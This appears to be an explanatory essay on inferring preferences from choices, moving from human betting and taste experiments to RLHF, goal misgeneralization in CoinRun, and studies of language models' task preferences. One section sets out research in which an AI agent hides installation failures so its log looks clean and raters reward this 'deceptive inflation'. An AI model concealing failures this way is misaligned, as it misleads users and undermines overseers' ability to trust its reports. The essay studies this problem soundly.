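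When the two kinds of screen are equally likely, any total is compatible with wanting to win and with wanting to lose. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024) study the general case, where an observer knows how often someone took each action but not in which state, and work out which combinations of values, odds and totals are consistent.

Caplin and Martin varied the odds in an experiment. They asked 36 people to choose among three lists of 20 numbers, without calculators or scratch paper, and paid them $8 if they chose the list with the largest sum and $4 if they didn't. When each list was equally likely to have the largest sum, people chose the first in 32% of rounds. When they knew that the first list would be the best about 46% of the time, they chose it in 70% of rounds. They also found the best list 56% of the time, more often than if they had always chosen the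 first, and they couldn't have done better by replacing every choice of one list with another. A tester who looked only at positions would diagnose a strong position bias, but people seem to have used the odds to make up for what they couldn't work out. Researchers testing hens and dogs don't have to consider this reason for choosing by position.

### Looking harder for more money

Caplin and Dean's students bet correctly 62% of the time for $2 and 77% for $30. Dean and Neligh instead paid people in chances of winning a cash prize, because in standard theory a 40% chance is worth twice a 20% chance, whereas $40 may be worth less than twice $20. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the pooled choices from the version Dean and Neligh published in 2023.

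| Chance of the prize for a correct bet | Bets red when more red | Bets red when more blue | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 26% | 67% |
| 40% | 66% | 24% | 71% |
| 70% | 66% | 22% | 72% |
| 95% | 72% | 22% | 75% |

How well someone tells two things apart depends partly on whether she has a reason to try. This complicates the advice to run a difference test before interpreting an even split. A woman who doesn't care which cola she gets has little reason to taste carefully, so she may fail the difference test *because* she is indifferent. To measure what she can detect rather than what she bothers to detect, a tester should pay her for correct answers.

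People can also fail to act on a preference because they have little reason to study their options. In another of Caplin and Dean's experiments, students could take $23 for certain or a gamble that paid $25 on screens with 51 red balls and $21 on screens with 49. They had little to gain from studying the screen, and they took the gamble on 23% of the screens where it paid $25 and 17% of those where it paid $21. Caplin and Dean then added a third option, worth $40 on screens with 49 red balls and nothing on the others. This made the screen worth studying, and students who found that it had 51 red balls could then take the gamble. On those screens, the share who took it rose from 23% to 39%. Since the third option paid nothing there, it could raise that share only by giving students a reason to look.

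More money doesn't improve performance in every task. If people already see all they can at low stakes, attending as they do at high stakes wouldn't improve their results at low ones. Caplin and colleagues tested this with data from several experiments. They found strong evidence that people are less attentive than they could be at low stakes when judging the colours of balls, recognising shapes and counting balls. They found no such evidence for judging the size of an angle, perhaps because looking at an angle for longer doesn't help. They also describe earlier work on a program trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where the training penalties for errors served as the stakes. As with most of the human tasks, the results didn't fit a fixed capacity, but replacing every instance of one answer with another wouldn't have improved them.

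If raising the prize makes Cleo more accurate, that shows she can see a difference and wants to win. If she still bets red half the time on each kind of screen, she may have reached the limit of what she can tell apart, or she may not want the prize. The experimenter should then try an easier screen.

### How long people take

The time people take to choose is another source of evidence. Suppose Tess chooses between tea and coffee every morning. On 60% of mornings she prefers coffee by one unit of value, and on the other 40% she prefers tea by five units. She chooses coffee more often, but tea is worth 1.4 units more to her on average, so a tally of her choices would give the wrong answer about which she values more.

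The wrong answer comes from assuming that her leanings are equally strong in both directions. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) argue that inferring preferences from choices that vary requires an assumption about how the variation is distributed. They show that response times can replace such assumptions if the times meet a simple condition.

Suppose people decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, and Tess asks for tea at once but hesitates before asking for coffee. An observer can pick a deadline, say two seconds, and count only the choices she makes before it. If coffee led at every deadline, the observer could conclude that she values it more on average, because its lead couldn't come only from weak leanings. But tea leads at the early deadlines, and coffee overtakes it only when the observer includes her slow choices. The observer therefore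 shouldn't infer from the full tally that she prefers coffee, though the response times don't prove that she prefers tea.

Response times can also help explain an even split. If someone takes a long time over every choice, the options probably seem close to her. If she chooses quickly whichever option she picks, she may have strong preferences that change from day to day.

But both inferences assume that the chooser is comparing the options. A man who always grabs the left-hand cup is quick because he isn't comparing anything. A student may take a long time because she is counting a hundred balls, which doesn't mean she hardly cares about the $30. Response times can help separate a weak preference from a strong one that varies, but an observer still needs some evidence that the chooser looked at the options.

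### Votes on two AI answers

Companies that build AI assistants also infer values from choices. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the one they think is better, and the company trains its model to produce the kind of answer that raters pick. This is the basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

To get from picks to values, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write for whole sequences of a system's actions. For two answers A and B, it is

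P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(A) − r(B)])).

Here r is the value of an answer to the rater and β is a positive number that measures how consistently she picks the better one. This is Luce's 1959 rule for a choice between two options, with v equal to e^(βr). If p is the share of picks that go to A, the formula can be turned round to give

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)).

With β set to 1, a 75% share for A puts it 1.10 units ahead, and a 90% share puts it 2.20 units ahead. An even split gives the two answers the same value, because ln 1 is zero. Lang and colleagues explain that each choice rate corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so enough comparisons determine the values, except for a constant that could be added to all of them.

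This reasoning assumes that raters see everything that matters to them. Suppose one answer contains a working program and the other contains one that fails only on 29 February. If the raters can't find the fault, they may split evenly, as Cleo does between red and blue. Developers who apply the formula will then give both programs the same value, even if every rater would reject the faulty one if they knew about the fault.

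The same kind of error occurs when only a few raters can check whether an answer is right. Suppose raters who can check pick the right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, and all raters pick a friendly answer over a curt one 75% of the time. By the formula, correctness is worth 2.20 units to the raters who can check, and friendliness is worth 1.10. If only one rater in five can check and the others guess, the right answer gets 58% of the picks in pairs that differ only in correctness, which the formula converts into 0.32 units. A model trained on 0.32 for correctness and 1.10 for friendliness would favor a friendly wrong answer over a curt right one, although the raters who can check would choose the curt right answer three times out of four.

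So raters who can't check make the results noisier and also shrink the measured value of whatever is hard to check relative to whatever is easy to see. Collecting more votes from the same people doesn't correct this bias.

### Raters who go by appearances

Raters who can't check an answer can often judge it by something else instead of guessing. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that installs software while a user sees only its log. The installation fails, and the agent can either let the error message appear or redirect it so that the log looks clean. A user who sees a clean log can't tell whether the agent left the computer alone or hid a failure.

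Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. When she sees a clean log, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. A clean log is then worth −0.5 to her on average, and a visible error is worth −5. With β at 1, she will pick the clean log about 99% of the time, although both installations failed. In a way this is a very strong preference, since she can tell the two logs apart perfectly and prefers what she thinks the clean one means. But developers would be wrong to conclude that she values a hidden failure more than a visible one. Her mistake resembles that of the shoppers who expected the national brand to taste better, although they could taste both products.

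Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases standard training rewards the system for how good its work looks to the rater. They assume that what the rater sees depends in a fixed way on what the system did. If the resulting behaviour falls short of the best available, it must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the system makes its work look better than it is, as the agent does when it hides errors. In "overjustification", the system gives up some real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail to show the user it has been busy. They cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues as evidence that this kind of deception emerges when raters see only part of what happened or have little time.

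One remedy they explore is to model what raters believe. If developers know that the user takes a clean log to be harmless 90% of the time, they can interpret her picks accordingly. This improved the results in small trials, but it can't always recover what she wants. Her picks show only that a clean log is worth −0.5 to her on average. This would also be true if she valued a hidden failure and an untouched computer equally, at −0.5 each, so these picks don't show that she minds hidden failures at all. Other comparisons can sometimes settle the question, if the same events show up in them in a different way, but in other cases no amount of feedback will. Developers also have to find out what raters believe, and according to a proof that Lang and colleagues cite, behaviour alone can't reveal both a person's values and her way of choosing.

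A rater might not need to see more of the log. Lang and colleagues point out that if she knew exactly how the agent behaves in every situation, and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, her feedback would be correct even if she saw nothing. She would be like someone who can't tell one screen of balls from another but knows the odds. They call this case unrealistic, and a rater who knew that much about the agent would have little reason to rate it.

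### Testing the raters

Developers could collect state-dependent data on their own raters. They would mix the ordinary pairs of answers with pairs where they already know which answer is better, such as 200 pairs of programs in which one works and the other contains a planted fault. They would vary which program comes first and record how often each rater picks the one that works.

A rater who picks the working program 70% of the time can tell the programs apart to some extent, and her votes on similar pairs are useful. The test may overstate her ability, though, because planted faults could be easier to spot than those a model makes on its own. If she picks the working program only half the time, her even splits on other programs are no evidence that those programs are equally good. It would be better to omit those votes than to record them as ties.

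A rater who picks the working program only 35% of the time has the same record as Bea. If developers applied Caplin and Martin's condition mechanically, they would conclude that the rater wants programs that fail. It is much more likely that the faulty programs came with longer or more confident explanations and she responded to those. Bea could learn from her losses that she was betting the wrong way round, but a rater who never finds out which program worked can't correct herself this way. Training on the rater's votes would be worse than ignoring them. Telling raters the right answer after each planted pair might help them learn which impressions to distrust.

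A "can't tell" button, separate from "equally good", would also help with raters who know their limits. They could press it when an answer contains a 400-line program they have no time to run, and developers could send that pair of answers to someone who can test the program. But the user who picks the clean log wouldn't press the button, because she thinks she can tell which installation went better.

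## Game-playing programs: keeping a bishop and running past a coin

When a rater keeps voting for faulty code, we assume she wants working code but judges it badly. A chess program that never gives up a bishop, even when doing so would win the game, is harder to interpret. It may value its bishops, or it may be trying to win and playing badly.

In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a commenter imagined a tournament in which each chess program has a secret preference, such as keeping both bishops or hunting rooks, and strong players try to guess their opponents' preferences from the early moves. Armstrong, an AI researcher, asked whether a program that keeps its bishops really means to keep them, or whether a programmer just set the bishops' value too high.

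### Five explanations of one move

Suppose the program can either give up a bishop and deliver checkmate, or save the bishop and lose. It saves the bishop. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R, which says how much it wants each outcome, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. If π is what the agent does in every situation, a pair fits when p(R) = π. All of these pairs fit the program's move:

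| What it wants | Value of winning without the bishop | Value of losing with the bishop | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep its bishops | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher number |
| To lose its bishops | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower number |
| To win | 1 | 0 | Wrongly adds 2 for a saved bishop, then takes the higher number |
| To lose | −1 | 0 | Wrongly subtracts 2 for a saved bishop, then takes the lower number |
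| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Saves the bishop whatever the numbers are |

A program that keeps its bishops might want to keep them and be perfect at it, or it might want to lose them and always do the opposite of what would achieve that. An observer can make any other goal fit the same behavior, such as finishing the game quickly, by pairing it with a planner that ignores goals and saves bishops.

If the observer could assume that the program pursues its goal perfectly, he could in principle work out the goal by watching it in enough different situations. Without that assumption, more watching doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume he knows everything the program would do. For example, a program that plays brilliantly once its bishops are gone might want to win but overrate bishops, or it might want to keep its bishops first and to win second.

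A difference test would rule out the explanation that the program saves its bishops because it can't recognize a win. The observer could offer it the same checkmate for the sacrifice of a pawn instead of a bishop. If it takes the mate, it can evidently tell a winning line from a losing one. But a program that wants to win and gives bishops too much weight would also pass this test.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

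When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By this measure, an agent that wants to win and makes certain mistakes is about as simple as one that wants to lose and makes the opposite mistakes, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

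Some silly explanations of behaviour are also among the simplest. An explanation that pairs a goal with a planner has to produce the behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. Claiming that the agent wants exactly what it does adds almost nothing to that length. A sensible account of a person is much longer because it has to include the size of her mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need numbers like these for every bias she has.

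Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly pairs are nearly as short as possible, but only conjecture that the sensible ones are longer. Their proof also assumes a reasonable computer language, since someone could invent one that expresses the right answer in a single character. Even with these qualifications, relying on simplicity would be unwise. "It wants to keep its bishops" is shorter than "it wants to win but overrates bishops", even if the program overrates bishops only because the programmer accidentally typed an extra zero.

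They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these. People mostly agree about what others want because they share such assumptions.

### Whether the mirror image is a real rival

A forum user called Veedrac objected that the proof is about mathematical functions, and doesn't show that a person who competently pursues good outcomes is no simpler than a person who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that having a preference is an interpretation, which people apply to each other by instinct, rather than a fact about an agent. A superintelligent observer without that instinct could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational and want to do whatever they do.

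Veedrac answered with a comparison to temperature. We can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones without changing which of two things is hotter. Anders Celsius originally gave hotter things lower numbers, putting boiling water at 0 degrees and freezing water at 100.

This is a good answer to the mirror images, at least for programs. A programmer can write a chess program to maximize a score, or to minimize the same score with a minus sign in front, and nobody would say that the minus sign gives the program a wish to lose. But the comparison doesn't help with the bishops. If the code values a bishop at a thousand pawns, that number has the same effect whether we call it a preference or a mistake, and we can't work out which to call it by reading the code.

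### The cupcake and the cricket

The commenter with the chess tournament suggested assuming that agents learn from repetition. For example, a hungry toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket might put the cricket in their mouth and cry. Nothing the toddler does at this stage is evidence of a preference, because they may not know what either thing tastes like. But if they reliably take the cupcake and smile by the fiftieth repetition, an observer who assumes that they learn can infer that they prefer the cupcake, or something it leads to. The crying and smiling also become evidence, because the toddler cried after the choice they gave up and smiled after the one they kept.

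The commenter adds that looking at both foods matters because it means the person could have known there was a choice. The change in what they take is better evidence of this, since they could hardly have switched from the cricket to the cupcake without telling them apart.

We can apply the same assumption to a chess program that adjusts itself after each game. If it loses many games by saving bishops and gradually starts to sacrifice them, it makes sense to say it wanted to win and had overrated bishops. If it changes in other ways but still saves them, it becomes more plausible that it wants to keep them. A program that never changes provides no such evidence, so we might have to ask its programmer.

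The assumption can also mislead. Someone who smokes every day has had plenty of practice, and may still wish to quit.

### Assumptions about what people know and where they go wrong

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, deal with cases like the smoker by assuming that people's mistakes come from false beliefs, random error, and a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is available now. In one version of this tendency, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but changes her mind when the thirtieth day comes.

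Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, comes to a donut shop on the way, and goes in. Beth would also rather eat at the café, but she takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The model of Evans and colleagues uses such routes to calculate how likely each combination of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses is.

In one set of three trips, someone eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. The model gives a probability of 0.59, only slightly above chance, that she prefers the café. A model that allows only for random error gives the opposite answer, that she prefers donuts, so the assumptions determine the answer here.

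Beth's longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she thinks the shop is open, but if she knows it is closed, her liking for noodles doesn't affect where she walks, so her route is no evidence either way. As with the pizzerias Vesuvio and Bella Napoli, the observer has to know what she thought her options were.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain routes like these, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This suggests that the assumptions built into the model are roughly those people make about each other. But the model includes only mistakes its designers thought of, and none of its imaginary diners reliably does the opposite of what she wants. It's much less clear which mistakes to include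 for a chess program or a neural network.

### The coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, to train neural networks to play the game. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

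Someone who had seen only the training levels would naturally have said that the agent wanted the coin. The agent may have later run past the coin because it couldn't detect it, or because it detected the coin but was indifferent to it. It may also never have had a reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, because reaching one had always meant reaching the other. This last explanation is about how the agent came to behave as it does, so it could be true along with either of the others.

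An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often their agent would have hit an invisible coin, and found that it hit the real one somewhat more often. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that proposes a remedy, reports a similar gap between a standard agent, which got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The coin might have attracted the standard agent slightly, but the paper suggests that the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so got further and ran into more coins.

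The agent trained with the proposed remedy gave much better evidence that it could detect the coin, because it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent that only ran to the right would not have gone back.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going after it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then coped with coins anywhere. These results show that such networks can learn to find a moved coin when training rewards it, but not that the original agent could detect one. The changed training may have created the ability, the same problem that arose with the boy who learned to match pictures to objects.

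### What the network detects

The agent has an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues also gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall each of the 114 times it got there. An observer who went by the critic would therefore say that the agent wants to be next to the wall, while one who watched it play would say that it wants to go right. Neither would have reason to say that it wants the coin.

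The critic's estimates don't show whether the network detects the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already examined another network trained on CoinRun with the coin at the end, and found patterns of activity in a middle layer that responded to particular objects, including coins. Once, the coin pattern responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that happened to appear next to a wall, and the network's estimate of its chance of success briefly rose from 95% to 98%.

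A pattern can respond to coins without the network using it, just as a camera pointed at the screen registers every coin but does nothing with that information. Hilton and colleagues checked whether the network used its patterns for hazards by editing it to reduce those patterns' effect.

| Network | Levels failed because of buzzsaws | Levels failed because of enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% |
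| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% |

Each edit made the network much worse at avoiding one hazard and had almost no effect on the other. This is strong evidence that it was telling these hazards apart from their surroundings and acting on the difference. The edits didn't completely remove its ability to detect them, though. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so it must have had ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the pattern the researchers had found. For the same reason, failing to find a coin detector is only weak evidence that the network can't detect coins.

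When researchers tested this same network on levels with moved coins, it ran past the coins too. They found several patterns in the network that responded to coins, but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, so it's unclear how well the network can pick out a coin that isn't at the end of a level.

The evidence suggests that a CoinRun network can detect a coin in the usual place, but that the coin has little or no influence on where the agent goes. It is unclear whether the network can detect a coin elsewhere. Saying that the agent "prefers the end to the coin" would be misleading, because it suggests that the agent weighed one against the other. "It goes right" predicts the agent's behaviour just as well and, as with the frog that snaps at pellets, doesn't assume a distinction that the agent may not make.

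### Colour, shape and useless keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, out of 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the line to get there. Both objects appeared in random places, so a habit of going to one part of the maze can't explain this.

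The agent evidently responds to colour. These trials don't show whether it can also see shape, because a network that saw only colour would make the same choices. Offering it a yellow line and a yellow gem would help test this. If it reliably went to the line, it could tell the shapes apart, and its earlier choices would show that colour influences it more than shape when the two conflict. An even split wouldn't show whether it can see shape, and someone would have to look inside the network to find out.

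In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had.

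This agent can clearly detect keys and chests, so its mistake isn't like failing to see a coin. We could say that it wants keys, or that it wants to open chests and overrates keys, the same two explanations we had for the chess program. Letting it keep learning in the new mazes might help decide between them, as it did with the cupcake and the cricket. But if the designers kept rewarding it only for opening chests, they might be giving it a new goal rather than finding out what the old one was.

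### Testing ability and effort separately

Langosco and colleagues proposed a way of telling an agent with the wrong goal from one that has lost its skills. The observer compares how likely a path would be if the agent were trying to reach a particular square with how likely it would be if the agent were just following a fixed or random rule. In their small maze, a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, the probability was about 7%. The method works only because it assumes that any agent with a goal heads for it fairly efficiently, which excludes agents that have the opposite goal and fail at it perfectly.

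More recent work has tried to measure an agent's abilities separately and then check whether it uses them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked language models to build towers from simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. The researchers tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a block when that was its only task, and used the result to predict how good its towers would be if it tried equally hard in the larger task. They then calculated

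GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

For example, two randomly chosen blocks make a tower that is 15 cm high on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to build 17 cm towers but builds 16.5 cm ones. It gains 1.5 cm over chance out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that did worse than chance would get a negative score, like Bea, who lost 65 of her 100 bets.

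Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and companies have since replaced all of them with better ones. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most did not fully use their abilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure each several times, and went ahead without doing so. A tester who looked only at its lopsided towers might have concluded that it couldn't measure blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level it was capable of.

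The score depends on the model trying hard when measuring is its only task, so a model that was equally careless in both tasks would get a perfect score. A low score can also have causes other than a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, and a model with that goal would stop measuring early even if it also wanted a tall tower. It would be weighing height against speed, and the score would only show that it didn't fully pursue the goal in the prompt.

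*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures in general break down when the goal is out of reach. If a mouse can't get to any cheese, wandering at random does as well as anything else, so we can't distinguish it from trying to get the cheese. Likewise, if nothing the model can do affects the result, the formula above gives it a score of zero divided by zero. An undefined score seems correct here, because the model's behaviour gives no evidence about its goal. For a similar reason, Cleo's bets on red and blue didn't reveal whether she wanted the prize.

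### Checking moves against the agent's own map

If a program moves away from its goal, it may not want to get there, or it may be wrong about where the goal is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, mazes written out as text and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. They then compared its moves with its internal representation of the maze.

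Most of the model's mistakes in the ordinary mazes seem to come from limited ability. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. If the mistakes had come from a preference for going right, like the CoinRun agent's, reflecting the maze should have changed the results.

The researchers then added keys. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The 75% figure may overstate the key's attraction, because the model rarely made wrong moves in these mazes and some random mistakes would also have led towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67%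 of runs. The key seems to have attracted it a little, but we would need to know how often it took that route when the key was absent.

Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity how it represented the maze. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. So some moves that are wrong in the real maze may be sensible in the maze as the model represents it. These moves are not evidence that the model wants to be somewhere else, just as walking to a noodle shop that turns out to be closed isn't evidence of disliking noodles.

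A probe can show that the model contains the information without showing that the model uses it. The match between the map and the moves is some evidence that the model uses the map, but changing the map, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaws, would be a stronger test. If a researcher altered the model's internal activity so that the goal appeared on the left, and the model then turned left, we would know that it could tell the two positions apart and was heading for the goal.

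## Language models made to choose between tasks

A researcher who asks a language model which of two tasks it would rather do has to work out from its choices both whether it ranks the tasks and whether it can tell them apart. If she put the model in a maze, she could compare its moves with the goal she gave it, but here she has given it no goal.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered choices between tasks to 20 models from ten developers. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, so they don't have to decide whether the models are conscious or enjoy anything. Most earlier studies recorded only models' stated preferences. In this one, the model named its choice on the first line of its answer and then had to do that task.

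| Experiment | The two options | Choices per model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The same task with some number of items, or with twice as many | 900 |
| Questions | Two questions of different types, mostly from the website Quora | 900 |
| Jobs | Two work assignments from different industries | 720 |

Half of the tasks in the length experiment were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues. The jobs came from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments. To save money, the researchers cut off answers to the jobs after 300 tokens (pieces of words), but the models had no information about this limit when they chose. In all three experiments, the researchers randomized which option came first.

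### What the models chose

Wang and colleagues score the options on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. For nearly every model, the questions they call "leisure" questions scored highest. The researchers made these by letting models choose what to write about and then having a model invent questions that would lead to that kind of writing. Requests to explain a concept came next, and requests for recommendations and ethical judgments came last. The gap between the top and bottom types was typically over 600 points, enough for the top type to win about 97% of the time.

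The researchers also estimated how particular features of a question affect the models' choices. The last column below shows how often a model would choose a question with the feature over a similar one without it, converted from their scores pooled over all 20 models.

| Feature of the question | Score | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Much scope for a helpful answer | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
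| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest among the jobs and real estate lowest, though the models agreed less about jobs than about questions. In the length experiment, models took the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the answers would have been equally long. This gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between capability and the size of the gap was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

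Since the order was random, such steady choices are good evidence that the models responded to some difference between the options, but it's harder to say which one. For example, one of the leisure questions asks what is so special about fungi. It also asks for an explanation of a concept, a kind of task the models favor anyway, and it was written by a language model. A model may pick it because it is a leisure question, because it calls for an explanation, or because its wording resembles the model's own. Wang and colleagues accept that something correlated with their labels could be driving the choices. They could narrow it down, as Fido's owner might, by offering options that separate these descriptions, such as contemplative questions written by people alongside troubleshooting questions written by models.

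### A model that always picks the first task

Suppose a tester shows two models every pair of tasks in both orders. One model always picks the task shown first, and the other picks at random. With the first model, each task wins once and loses once against every other task, so all the tasks get the same score. With the second, the scores differ only by chance.

Wang and colleagues add a term for position to the Bradley-Terry formula. This term would be very large for the first model and close to zero for the second. But, as with the even split between the colas, it wouldn't show whether either model is indifferent or can't tell the tasks apart.

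Several real models came close to the first one. The table uses the fitted position terms to show how often a model would pick the first of two options it liked equally.

| Model | Questions | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| GPT 5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Sonnet 4.6 tends to choose the second option when the options are questions but the first when they are jobs, so a tester can't measure a model's bias once and subtract it from later experiments. A bias as strong as Llama's can also hide a real preference. If Llama preferred one job to another by 600 points, and the preferred job was presented second, it would still choose the first job 89% of the time.

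Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may let them consider both options more fully, and that the long job descriptions made the bias worse. If they are right, some of the weaker models resemble the adults who could pick out their favourite food from two but not from six. The models' bias would then come from difficulty taking in the options, and we could infer little from it about how much they care.

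### Firmer preferences or better discrimination

More capable models also chose more coherently. Wang and colleagues measure coherence by how often a model's choices among three options form a cycle. On the questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose (correlation −0.67), and preferences became stronger (correlation 0.51). Wang and colleagues conclude that capable models have "more determinate, more transitive, and more discriminating preferences".

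The trend could arise because models care more about the differences between tasks or because they recognise them more reliably. If three tasks are evenly spaced in value, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a model that picks the better of two neighbouring tasks 60% of the time will produce a cycle in about 22% of cases. At 75% the rate falls to 11%, and at 90% to 2%. As with the coffee cups, these rates don't show which of the two changes moved a model from 60% to 90%.

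Position bias is a third explanation. Each model apparently saw each pair of questions once, in a random order. If a model always takes the first option, the random order decides every result, and a quarter of all triplets will be cycles, just as if the model chose at random. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which could be chance with only 14 models left. For jobs, the remaining correlation was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no trend.

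They still regard the results for all 20 models as more representative, because they think a model with circular choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That seems wrong for an indifferent model. A man who doesn't mind which of three jams he gets, and always takes the nearest jar, hasn't contradicted himself if his choices go in a circle.

The length experiment is better evidence that preferences themselves get firmer. The instructions stated how many items each task had, and even a weak model can presumably tell 80 from 160. So the growing dislike of long, tedious tasks probably doesn't come from a growing ability to tell the options apart. It could still come from better foresight, if weaker models know that 160 is more than 80 but don't anticipate having to write out 160 conversions.

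### What the models' own labels can show

The researchers also had all 20 models label 514 questions on 15 features, such as how obscene or ambiguous a question was. Agreement averaged 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was highest for obscenity and for how specific a question was to one culture, both at 0.82, and lowest for ambiguity, at 0.30.

These labels are the closest the study comes to a difference test. A model that labels one question obscene and another clean has responded to a difference between them, without being asked which it prefers. There is also some evidence that models choose based on their own reading of the questions. Models strongly avoided questions they had themselves judged to be obscene, or to have an honest answer that would be unwelcome, even when other models had labelled those questions differently.

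But the figure of 0.57 doesn't explain why coherence rises with capability. It pools all 20 models, so it doesn't show whether the capable ones label more accurately than the weak ones. Models with similar training could also agree on a wrong label. Two models could notice the same content but rate it differently, one as "high" and the other as "medium". The labels don't cover the jobs, where position bias was worst. And a model that correctly labels a question when asked about obscenity may not have noticed the obscenity when it was choosing.

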